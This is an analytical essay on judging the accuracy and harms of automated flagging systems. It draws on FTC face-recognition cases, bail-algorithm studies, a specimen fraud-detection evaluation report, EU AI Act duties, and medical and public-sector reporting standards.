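Sometimes a company has no test result behind its accuracy claim. IntelliVision told potential customers that its face recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, and advertised "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* alleges that the company had no tests to support either claim. In NIST's tests, IntelliVision's algorithms ranked outside the top 100 for avoiding missed matches. That ranking doesn't show how far they were behind the best algorithms, or how often they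 matched the wrong people.

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that American regulators banned from using face recognition in its shops, made no claim about its software's accuracy. From 2012 to 2020, the software alerted staff when a customer seemed to match someone on a list of suspected shoplifters and other troublemakers. The FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid never asked either of its suppliers for test results and did not measure false alerts during its pilot. One supplier's contract disclaimed the accuracy of the product. Many of the pictures on the list were blurry or badly lit, so even a good laboratory result would not have reliably predicted how the software performed in the shops.

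The settlements deal mostly with what companies may claim. Workado's order, which the FTC finalized in 2025, bars the company from claiming that its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence. IntelliVision's order is similar and dates from January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025). A court approved Evolv's in December 2024. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) shows that Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations and had to let some schools cancel their contracts. Only Rite Aid's order, which a court entered in February 2024, restricts how a company uses a system on people. The FTC says that, besides the five-year ban, Rite Aid must stop using any similar biometric system if it can't control the risks to customers.

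Performance in use can also be better than in a test. Essex Police reported a far lower rate of false alerts with Corsight's face recognition software than the National Physical Laboratory had measured at a middle setting. The police may have used a stricter threshold or a shorter list. An organisation can't know whether its own results will be better or worse than the test results until it measures them.

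### Whether the system beats the people it replaces

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that an algorithm can beat human decision-makers. It compares a machine learning model with American judges deciding on bail. The law required these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be rearrested.

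Nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved, but the cases had been assigned to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers can see how the lenient judge's 90 behaved, so they can have the model choose the ten riskiest to jail and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. Both groups are the same size and come from similar defendants, so if the model's group behaves better, it is because the model is better at judging risk, not because it jailed more people.

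In the study's simulations, the model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the judges' mistakes. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk, and often released high-risk people whose current charge was minor. Stricter judges jailed additional people across the whole range of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges outperformed them, probably because it applied their usual reasoning more consistently.

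Later research supports the narrower conclusion that some decisions, but not necessarily all, should be delegated to an algorithm. Using the same data, Ashesh Rambachan estimated in 2024 that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide the cases where those mistakes occurred gave better results than leaving every case to the judges. Whether it was better to let the algorithm decide every case depended on how much weight one gave to each kind of error.

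Ben-Michael (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed the randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool that courts use. Letting the score decide alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, and would have imposed unnecessarily harsh bail terms more often. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results, though current models may do better. Other judges might be easier to outperform than the one in the trial.

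The two studies tested different kinds of tools. The 2018 model was built with modern machine learning for the study, whereas the Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine factors. Most tools in use resemble the Assessment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real use of advanced machine learning for this purpose, by Pennsylvania's parole board. A court that buys a points-based tool can't use the 2018 result to justify it.

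### What a fair comparison needs

To compare a system with people fairly, researchers need to give both the same cases and information and judge both by the same outcome, and each of these conditions is hard to meet.

In laboratory experiments, volunteers sometimes predict reoffending as well as an algorithm and sometimes do worse. The volunteers usually see a short list of relevant facts, and in one well-known study they learned after each prediction whether they were right. Real judges get no such feedback and must weigh police reports, victims' statements and a defendant's manner in court, much of which may mislead them. These experiments may therefore make people look better at prediction than they are at work. But judges can also learn useful facts missing from the algorithm's data, such as whether a defendant has a gang tattoo, and an experiment that withholds such facts puts people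 at a disadvantage. The most useful test for deciding whether to delegate gives people and the algorithm the information each would have in practice.

The outcome has to be one that both sides are trying to predict or prevent. A judge passing sentence also considers punishment and deterrence. If researchers score the judge only on reoffending, they will count some deliberate choices as mistakes. This was less of a problem in the bail study because the law limited what judges could consider.

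Researchers also have to distinguish better predictions from a change in leniency. In one simulation, following the recommendations of a Virginia sentencing tool would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. That may be a good trade, and it was broadly what the legislature wanted, but it doesn't show that the tool predicted better than the judges.

Many human judges may not consider each person individually, although people sometimes defend them on that ground. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites research on British bail decisions in which decision trees with only a few cues accurately reproduced what judges decided. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a rule with two factors was the best match for 75.5% of participants in that research. A simple rule can match someone's decisions even if they didn't use it, but the finding makes it harder to assume that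 people judge each case individually. The organisation should compare its system with what its staff actually do, and also with a simple rule or random selection.

### Whether the system's mistakes are worse in kind

Two processes can make the same number of mistakes and still harm people very differently. Suppose 10,000 creditworthy people each apply to ten lenders, and every lender wrongly refuses 10% of them.

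| | Lenders err independently | All lenders use one model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People refused at least once | About 6,500 | 1,000 |
| People refused by all ten | Almost certainly none | 1,000 |

Each lender's accuracy is the same in both columns. When the mistakes are independent, most people are refused by at least one lender but can get a loan from another. When all the lenders use the same model, 9,000 people have no trouble and 1,000 can't borrow at all. Real lenders would probably fall between these extremes, because they use different models but much of the same data.

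The same thing can happen within one organisation. At Rite Aid, a single picture on the list set off more than 900 alerts in five days in over 130 shops, from New York to Los Angeles. Staff asked several customers to leave because of these alerts. A security guard who kept making the same mistake could have done so in only one shop at a time.

Human mistakes aren't fully independent either. Judges can share prejudices, and a defendant from a group that many of them distrust may fare badly in any courtroom. When judges differ, the result depends on who hears the case, which is unfair in another way. Studies of asylum cases have found extreme differences between judges even though cases were assigned to them at random.

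The best reply to the worry about shared errors is that consistent mistakes are easier to find and fix. Someone who discovers a fault in a program can correct it everywhere at once and search the records for everyone it affected, which no one can do with a tired judge's mistakes. Rite Aid, for example, could have prevented more than 1,000 alerts by deleting one picture, which staff in the Bronx had added in May 2020. The alerts it produced by July made up nearly 5% of the company's total for the period, and over 99% of them came from shops in or near Los Angeles.

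Rite Aid left the picture on the list even though every outcome staff recorded for its alerts was "Bad Match". They had recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of those alerts, and across the company they left about two thirds of all alerts without one. Consistency makes a mistake easier to fix only if someone records what happened, looks for patterns and has the authority to act on them; otherwise, the same mistake keeps harming people.

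Software also makes mistakes that few people would make. Rite Aid's system matched a Black woman to a picture of what employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". The mistake should have been easy to catch, but employees called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the alert was wrong.

### Whether a person will catch the mistakes that matter

The experiments on reviewers support a weaker premise than the argument needs, because reviewers catch only some mistakes and also reject some correct flags. The mistakes they miss may be the most convincing ones, which aren't necessarily the least harmful.

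Rite Aid's staff had little chance of checking alerts properly. The alerts generally didn't show the software's confidence score. The company told staff to call out the listed person's name before asking anyone to leave, but most entries on the list had no full name, and many had no name at all.

The fourth premise also conflicts with the reason for delegating. Careful review takes time, so an organisation that pays for it gives up some of the savings. If the organisation cuts reviewers' time because the system is accurate, it can no longer count on them to catch the remaining mistakes.

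### When a total is the right measure

Aggregate figures are useful for choosing between two systems. With C_FP and C_FN as the costs of the two errors, as in the lending example, the total harm is:

total harm = false positives × C_FP + false negatives × C_FN

When the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the weighted total is the number of errors multiplied by a constant, so the more accurate system is better. When they aren't, the weighted total is the right measure, provided several conditions hold. Both systems must be tested on the population where one of them will be used, with reliable labels, and their flags must lead to the same action. The people choosing between the systems must agree on how harmful each kind of error is. Each error of a given kind must also add the same amount of harm, whoever suffers it and however many they have suffered before. The ten lenders fail this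 last condition, because a tenth refusal does far more harm than a first.

The table compares the system from the running example, A, with an invented alternative, B. B wrongly flags fewer of the people without the property (about 2%, compared with 5% for A) but misses more of those with it (30%, compared with 10%). In the last column, a false positive counts as 1 and a miss as 5.

| Base rate among 100,000 people | System | False positives | Misses | Accuracy | Total harm |
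|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | A | 4,950 | 100 | 94.95% | 5,450 |
| 1% | B | 2,000 | 300 | 97.7% | 3,500 |
| 10% | A | 4,500 | 1,000 | 94.5% | 9,500 |
| 10% | B | 1,818 | 3,000 | 95.2% | 16,818 |

B is more accurate in both populations, but it does less harm only in the first.

The people choosing don't have to agree on exactly how much worse a miss is than a false positive. At the 1% base rate, B produces 2,950 fewer false positives but 200 more misses, so it is better unless a miss is more than 14.75 times as bad as a false positive. People who think a miss is twice as bad and people who think it is ten times as bad can both choose B. If one system makes fewer errors of both kinds, it does less total harm however the errors are weighted.

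Even a correct total shows only which of the two systems is better. Both may be too harmful to use.

### Objecting to a rule that reduces total error

Suppose a court replaces its judges with an AI system, and the number of harmless defendants it detains falls from 100 to 80. The judges would have released some of those 80. A defender of the system could tell them that the judges would have detained other harmless defendants instead, and that before anyone knew who would be wrongly detained, everyone had reason to prefer the rule with fewer mistakes.

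This argument is persuasive if the new rule lowered everyone's risk. But total error can fall while some people's risk rises, as in this invented example.

| Harmless defendants | Wrongly detained by judges | Wrongly detained by the system |
|---|---|---|
| 900 with a local address | 90 (10%) | 54 (6%) |
| 100 with an out-of-state address | 10 (10%) | 26 (26%) |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

People with an out-of-state address can reasonably object, even if they accept that the system makes fewer mistakes overall. Their objection gives the court a reason to look for a better rule, but it doesn't prove that the court should go back to its judges, who would wrongly detain 36 more people with local addresses. If judges decided the out-of-state cases and the system decided the rest, the court would wrongly detain 64 people, fewer than under either rule alone. The court would have to justify using different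 procedures for the two groups, but neither group would be worse off than before.

A person may also object that the organisation ignored evidence it could easily have checked. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* argues that judges should be able to override a rule when the data contain errors or the case is unusual. It also favours individual decisions where highly relevant information, including moral considerations, isn't readily available to train an algorithm. A defendant whose file wrongly includes someone else's conviction has a strong complaint if nobody can correct the file, however few mistakes the system makes overall.

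Judges who can override a system for good reasons can also override it for bad ones. The bail study suggests that unrestricted discretion would bring back many of the mistakes the system was meant to prevent. A court could limit those mistakes by requiring judges to name the error or missing fact behind each override, then checking whether the overrides improved decisions. Putting a human in charge doesn't answer the defendant's complaint unless that person reads the file.

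## What an evaluation report should contain

A good evaluation report gives officials the information they need to decide whether to use a flagging system, where to set the threshold, how much human review to pay for and when to switch the system off. An accuracy of 94.95% doesn't help with any of these decisions. The essential information fits on one page.

### What each decision depends on

An evaluation report has to compare the system with the current process on the same cases, because the decision to use the system depends on whether it does better. The report should give the numbers of correct flags, wrong flags, missed cases and people correctly left alone, as well as rates. An official can calculate sensitivity, PPV and the other rates from these four counts, but can't work out the counts from an accuracy figure or an AUC. The report should also give the base rate and its source,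 and explain who decided the right answer in each case and on what evidence.

To choose a threshold, the official needs the four counts at more than one setting and a description of the harm each kind of error does. Some evaluators combine these into one weighted score. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, warn that such scores contain value judgements that are hard to see from outside. In their example of software that looks for skin cancer, counting a missed cancer as a fixed number of false alarms assumes that someone can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. Evaluators can leave that judgement to the official by describing each harm in its own units, such as days without benefits.

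How much review is needed depends on how many errors remain after reviewers have checked the flags in the time they will actually have. To decide when to stop using the system, the official needs a list of changes that would make the results out of date, and regular checks against a limit set in advance. Differences between groups can affect all four decisions, and the report should give a range for every estimate from a sample.

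### A specimen report

Suppose the agency in the running example pays benefits and is looking for incorrect claims. It scored 100,000 claims. Staff who couldn't see the scores then checked random samples of 1,000 of the 5,850 flagged claims and 9,415 of the rest. They found 154 incorrect claims in the first sample and 10 in the second. The specimen scales these results up to all 100,000 claims, with 95% ranges in brackets. Any details not in earlier versions of the example are invented.

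| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to use version 2.1 to choose which claims staff check |
| Threshold | 70 out of 100 |
| Correct flags | 900 (770 to 1,030) |
| Wrong flags | 4,950 (4,820 to 5,080) |
| Missed cases | 100 (50 to 180) |
| Correctly left alone | 94,050 (93,970 to 94,100) |
| Base rate | 1% (0.9% to 1.2%), from the two random samples |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15.4% (13% to 18%) |
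| Share of incorrect claims found | 90% (83% to 95%) |
| Labels | Staff compared claims with payroll and bank records. Second checkers agreed on 94% of 500 claims. "Incorrect" includes honest mistakes. |
| Claimants under 60 | 18.5% of flags correct (16% to 21%); system flags 4% of correct claims |
| Claimants aged 60 or over | 9.2% of flags correct (6% to 12%); system flags 9% of correct claims |
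| Missed cases by age | Too few in the sample to compare |
| Same number of claims chosen by caseworkers | 351 incorrect claims found, before review |
| Same number chosen at random | About 59 found, before review |
| System with reviewers, ten minutes per flag | 603 incorrect claims stopped (520 to 680); 1,040 correct claims stopped (700 to 1,500) |
| Harm from each error | Correct claim stopped: 21 days without payment on average. Incorrect claim missed: £900 overpaid on average. |
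| Threshold of 60 | 950 correct flags, 9,900 wrong |
| Threshold of 80 | 700 correct flags, 1,485 wrong |
| Results no longer apply if | The software, threshold or claim form changes, or reviewers get less than ten minutes per flag |
| Stop if | Fewer than 20 of the 200 flags checked each month are correct |

The system clearly chooses claims better than caseworkers do, but an official might still reject it because, even after review, it would stop 1,040 correct claims to catch 603 incorrect ones. A different threshold might be better. Lowering it to 60 would flag 50 more incorrect claims but add 4,950 wrong flags, or 99 for each extra incorrect claim found. Raising it to 80 would miss 200 more incorrect claims but avoid 3,465 wrong flags, about 17 for each one missed. Reviewers would then have 2,185 flags instead of 5,850 and could spend almost 27 minutes on each in the same total hours.

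The results by age should worry the official too. About nine in ten flags on claimants aged 60 or over are wrong. Those with correct claims are also more than twice as likely to be flagged as younger people with correct claims. The agency should find out why before it stops any payments.

The stopping rule allows for chance variation. If 15.4% of flags are still correct, fewer than 20 of 200 would be correct in only about one month in a hundred. If the share fell by half, the rule would take effect in more than four months out of five.

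Most of the work goes into estimating missed cases. If staff had checked only 941 unflagged claims and found one incorrect, the estimate would still be about 100 missed cases, but with a range of about 3 to 560.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act covers many systems that flag people. It classes systems as "high-risk" if they are part of certain regulated products or are used for listed sensitive purposes, including some in policing, credit scoring and public benefits. It does not cover systems that are only for military use.

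According to *Article 15* in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy", and their instructions must declare that level and the metrics used. "Accuracy" here means more than the share of cases a system classifies correctly. As *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) explains, the Commission defined it for the bodies that write technical standards as "the capability of the AI system to perform the task". The provider, usually the developer, chooses the metrics and justifies them.

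The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for the organisation that will use the system to cover the expected accuracy, circumstances that could change it and, "when appropriate", performance for particular groups. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents of a longer technical file, which is mainly for regulators. They include how the developer labelled the data, signed and dated test reports, accuracy for particular groups, and a plan for monitoring the system in use. Neither document has to contain the base rate, PPV or the four counts. A provider could include them, but it could also choose AUC and explain why that suits the system. *Recital 74*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, urges providers to avoid misleading statements about performance, but a recital explains a law and creates no separate duty.

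The Act's rules on human review are mostly about design. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable reviewers to override the system and to stay aware of automation bias. The rules do not require anyone to measure how many of the system's errors reviewers catch. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

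An organisation needs to test its own staff to know whether requiring a second reviewer to confirm each match prevents enough false matches to justify losing some true ones. In the hardest group of faces that Edakoth and colleagues tested, a reviewer accepted 21% of false matches and 67% of true ones. If two reviewers made their mistakes independently, both would accept about 4% of the false matches and 45% of the true ones. In practice, different people tend to make mistakes on the same faces, so both percentages would be higher.

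None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

| System | Date the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system on the list of sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 |
| New system in a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| Older system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older system | Only after a significant change in its design |

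A private lender could therefore keep using a credit model from before December 2027 for years without having to meet these duties, as long as nobody significantly changes its design.

The standard on accuracy, prEN 18229-2, was still under development when AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, wrote its *Robustness guideline*. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard to describe procedures and leave acceptable error rates to providers, most of whom can assess their own compliance. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. It was originally due to issue a binding template.

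### Standards for biometrics and machine learning

ISO/IEC 19795, a series of international standards for testing biometric systems, focuses on the algorithm's errors. Edakoth and colleagues point out that some parts cover the staff who operate the equipment, but none covers the people who review matches. Forensic guidelines do describe a reviewer's job, but treat it as separate from the algorithm. A buyer who relies on these standards would not learn how well reviewers catch a product's errors.

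ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 technical specification for classification software in general, describes how to calculate measures such as precision and recall and how to compare models statistically. It doesn't specify how many errors an organisation should accept. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues find the same gap in international testing standards more widely.

Many developers publish a model card, a short description of a model that a group of mostly Google researchers proposed in 2019. The template has space for the intended use, the threshold, and results for separate groups and combinations of groups, so a full card would contain much of the specimen. But publishing one is usually voluntary, and a developer who doesn't know where customers will use the model can't supply the base rates there or test the customers' reviewers.

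### Medical reporting guidelines

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for longer. STARD 2015 is a 30-item checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests. More than 200 journals endorse it, and studies that follow it report their main results more completely, according to *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Predict and Manage Complications in Patients With Multimorbidity*. Studies should include a table of the test's results against the true diagnoses, which for a yes-or-no test gives the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. They should also include a diagram of how patients moved through the study, showing how many dropped out before their true diagnosis was known.

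Several newer guidelines deal with AI. STARD-AI, from 2025, extends the original STARD checklist. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, it emphasizes where the data came from, who labelled them, testing on outside data and fairness. TRIPOD+AI is a similar guideline for models that predict what will happen to a patient. DECIDE-AI covers the early stage, when a few clinicians first use a system with patients, and includes how often they disagreed with it and why. CONSORT-AI, for clinical trials, adds 14 items to an existing checklist. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, these include the version of the algorithm, how people interacted with it and an analysis of its errors.

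The table compares the contents of the specimen with the AI Act and STARD-AI.

| Item | AI Act | STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Four counts at the threshold in use | Not required | Required |
| Base rate | Not required | Follows from the counts, but only for the people tested |
| PPV and missed cases, with ranges | Provider chooses the metrics | Accuracy measures with ranges |
| How the labels were made | Required | Required |
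| Results by group | Required in the technical file | Covered under fairness |
| Comparison with the current process | Not required | Not required |
| Errors left after human review | Not required | Not the main subject; DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI come closer |
| Harm from each error | Risks, but not for each kind of error | Harm from the test itself |
| Conditions that change the result | Required | Limitations of the study |

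Many researchers don't follow the guidelines. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of software that analyses children's breathing sounds, tried to rebuild the four counts for studies that hadn't published them, but many studies gave too few figures. *TRIAGE* finds that papers on diagnostic AI often leave out how the researchers chose the threshold, how results differed between groups and how uncertain the results were. Raji and Liu cite a survey that criticised widespread failure to follow CONSORT-AI and a related guideline among 41 randomised trials of medical AI.

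Researchers can follow a guideline and still publish a PPV that means little outside the study. *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* says it follows the principles of STARD-AI. It reports PPV from 25 patients with one type of liver cancer and 25 with another, so the figure applies only where the two types are equally common. The system in the running example would have a PPV of 94.7% in an evenly split sample, but its PPV among the agency's claimants is 15.4%.

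*The LEADING guideline* argues that no established reporting guideline, including STARD and TRIPOD+AI, fully covers diagnoses that a panel of experts reaches after reviewing several sources of evidence. The same gap affects a welfare agency that relies on investigators to judge whether a flag was correct, or a platform that relies on moderators. Its report should describe what evidence the investigators or moderators saw, whether they worked independently and how often they disagreed.

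### Public registers and the Dutch audit

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, its abandoned welfare model, describes the model's purpose, the data it used, the employees who would handle each case, and the instructions and training meant to stop staff from trusting the model too much. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, about two years after the model went out of use, but the entry does not say that the model failed or give its error counts, PPV or threshold.

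British government departments publish similar records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The record for the benefit advances model leaves out the scale of the model's use, so readers can't work out how many people it wrongly flagged. In the United States, a White House memorandum of April 2025 told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. The memorandum didn't require agencies to publish any particular error rates, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive its requirements.

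An outside auditor can check claims that a register only records. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) examined nine algorithms at nine organisations against basic requirements the auditors had drawn up in 2021. Three of the nine met all the requirements. One matched traffic fines to vehicle registrations, one decided whether people were medically fit to drive, and one checked benefit payments.

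The failures were often basic. Police used a system to forecast where and when crime was likely but did not check it for bias. The office responsible for identity data could not independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photos correctly. This office and the migration directorate had hired outside suppliers to develop and manage their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

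The auditors chose algorithms for their large effect on people and high risk of misuse, so the result doesn't mean that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail. The audit still shows that auditors can find serious problems without knowing a system's error rates. The minister responsible for digitisation promised action, but the Netherlands Court of Audit found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". The auditors also warned that switching an algorithm off has risks, because staff then have more manual work and receive fewer warnings of misuse.

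Passing such an audit doesn't prove that a system's flags are reliable, because an organisation can have clear responsibilities and secure data while its model barely beats random selection. Amsterdam used the Court's framework to manage the risks of Smart Check, but the model still performed poorly in the pilot.

### A warning label for judges

Pollanen proposes showing the most important figure to the person who decides. A report that flags a defendant as a high risk of violence would carry a label for the judge, stating that the flag "is correct approximately 1 in 9 times". The label would also state that this is well below "more likely than not", and that courts would have to detain nine flagged defendants to prevent one violent offence.

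Pollanen calls the last figure, which is 1 divided by PPV, the number needed to detain. For a tool with a likelihood ratio of 4, it is six at a base rate of 5%, nine at 3%, 13 at 2% and 25 at 1%. The idea comes from medicine, where researchers count how many patients a doctor must treat for one to benefit. A medical treatment can be worthwhile even when that number is much higher than nine, because treating a patient who doesn't benefit usually does far less harm than detaining a harmless defendant.

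Pollanen also recommends that courts not use these flags to support high-confidence detention decisions when PPV is below 20%. A tool with a likelihood ratio of 4 reaches that PPV only when the base rate is at least about 6%, which is higher than the rate of violent felony arrests in most places. The recommendation would therefore rule out most current uses of the flags for that purpose.

The label would be better with local figures and a range. Pollanen estimates that current tools have likelihood ratios of 2 to 6, so at a 3% base rate the flag could be right anywhere from one time in 17 to one time in six. The judge also needs to know the risk for defendants without a flag. If the COMPAS error rates held at a 3% base rate, about 12 in 100 flagged defendants would be violent, compared with two in 100 of the others. A judge who saw only the first number might dismiss a flag that indicates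 a higher risk, and one who heard only that flagged defendants were six times as likely to be violent might detain too many of them.

### Whether better reports change decisions

People understand error rates better as counts. In 1995, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students problems much like the running example. The students got about 16% of the answers right when the problems used percentages, and 46% when they used natural frequencies, meaning counts of people such as "900 of the 5,850". Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs later reviewed many such experiments and found a similar improvement, from about 4% to 24%. Most people in those experiments still got the answer wrong even with counts, so an evaluation report should state PPV outright instead of expecting readers to calculate it.

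In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range for facts such as unemployment figures lowered people's trust in the number only slightly, while a vague verbal warning that it was uncertain lowered trust more. The experiments weren't about flags on individuals, but they support printing "13% to 18%" rather than "these figures are uncertain", even though officials sometimes fear that ranges will make people distrust a report.

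People can understand a figure without acting on it. In the experiments on reviewers, telling people how reliable or well tested a system was did not always change how they used its advice. Judges may already discount risk scores. Pollanen cites a study in which introducing the Public Safety Assessment had very little effect on how many people courts detained, and suggests that judges may sense how little they can learn from the flags. If so, a label would confirm what they already believe and change few decisions.

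An organisation can test this by randomly varying what its reviewers see, but Raji and Liu show that such trials can mislead. Suppose judges pay more attention to scores the more often they see them. Let b be the chance that a judge would follow a score that conflicts with their own view if they had seen hardly any scores, and let a be the increase in that chance once they see one in every case. If the trial shows scores in half of the cases, the chance is b + a/2. Under full use it is b + a. Let ρ be the change in the detention rate if judges always followed the scores. The trial then underestimates the effect of full use by:

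(b + a) × ρ − (b + a/2) × ρ = aρ/2

If b is 20%, a is 40 percentage points and ρ is 30 percentage points, the trial would measure a 12-point increase in detention due to the scores, but full use would raise detention by 18 points.

If judges instead pay less attention as "high risk" flags pile up, the trial overestimates the effect, because full use produces more flags than the trial did. Raji and Liu recommend assigning each decision-maker to a single condition, so that some judges see the scores in every case and others never do. Using data from the trial of the Public Safety Assessment, they simulated several ways of assigning scores, and the estimated effect for some groups of defendants changed by up to a factor of ten. The simulation depends on assumptions about how judges behave, so it shows that the problem could be large but not how large it is in a real court. Assigning judges this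 way also requires many of them, because with only two, a difference in results might just mean that one is stricter.

The specimen report therefore says that its results apply when reviewers spend ten minutes on each flag. A fuller report would also give the number of flags each reviewer received per day, the share that were wrong, and what reviewers knew about the system. If any of these changes a lot, the agency should test the reviewers again.

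### Secrecy, cost and missing answers

Agencies that look for fraud have good reasons to keep some details secret, because a fraudster who knew the threshold and the data behind the score could try to stay below it. But learning that 85% of a system's flags are wrong, or that older people get more of them, would probably not help anyone evade it. An agency could publish those figures and show only an auditor the threshold and the kinds of fraud the system misses most often. The amended AI Act provides one route for this, because public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the authority that supervises the market. Armed forces have stronger reasons for secrecy, but they could give their reports to legislators with security clearance.

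Vendors and managers may manipulate the evaluation by testing on easy cases, or by trying several thresholds and reporting only the best result. Signed and dated test reports make this easier to discover later. The agency can prevent more of it by recording the threshold, sample and stopping rule before the test and letting an outsider draw the sample.

The specimen's 10,415 checks would take about 1,740 hours at ten minutes each, roughly a year's work for one employee. An agency could start with the 1,000 flagged claims, which would take 167 hours. If too few flags were correct, it could abandon the system without counting missed cases. Agencies that buy the same software could also share the cost of testing it, though each would still have to measure its own base rate and its reviewers' performance. The law already makes some allowance for cost by letting smaller companies provide simplified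 technical documentation under the European Commission's *Article 11*.

Sometimes nobody can find out whether a flag was correct. A lender can't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, but it can report how many it refused and give its results under the best and worst assumptions about them. The range may be as wide as LendingClub's, but it lets readers see how little they can conclude from the repayment records. Approving a few applicants at random would narrow the range. A court can't reasonably release defendants it considers dangerous just to see what they do, so a wide range may be the best an evaluator can offer in those cases.

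Long reports can also go unread. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists the length of STARD-AI as a possible barrier to its use. Auditors need the full test results, but the official needs only the one-page summary. A reviewer with ten minutes per flag perhaps needs only a single line above each case: "About 15 of every 100 flags are correct, but about 9 of every 100 are correct when the claimant is 60 or over."
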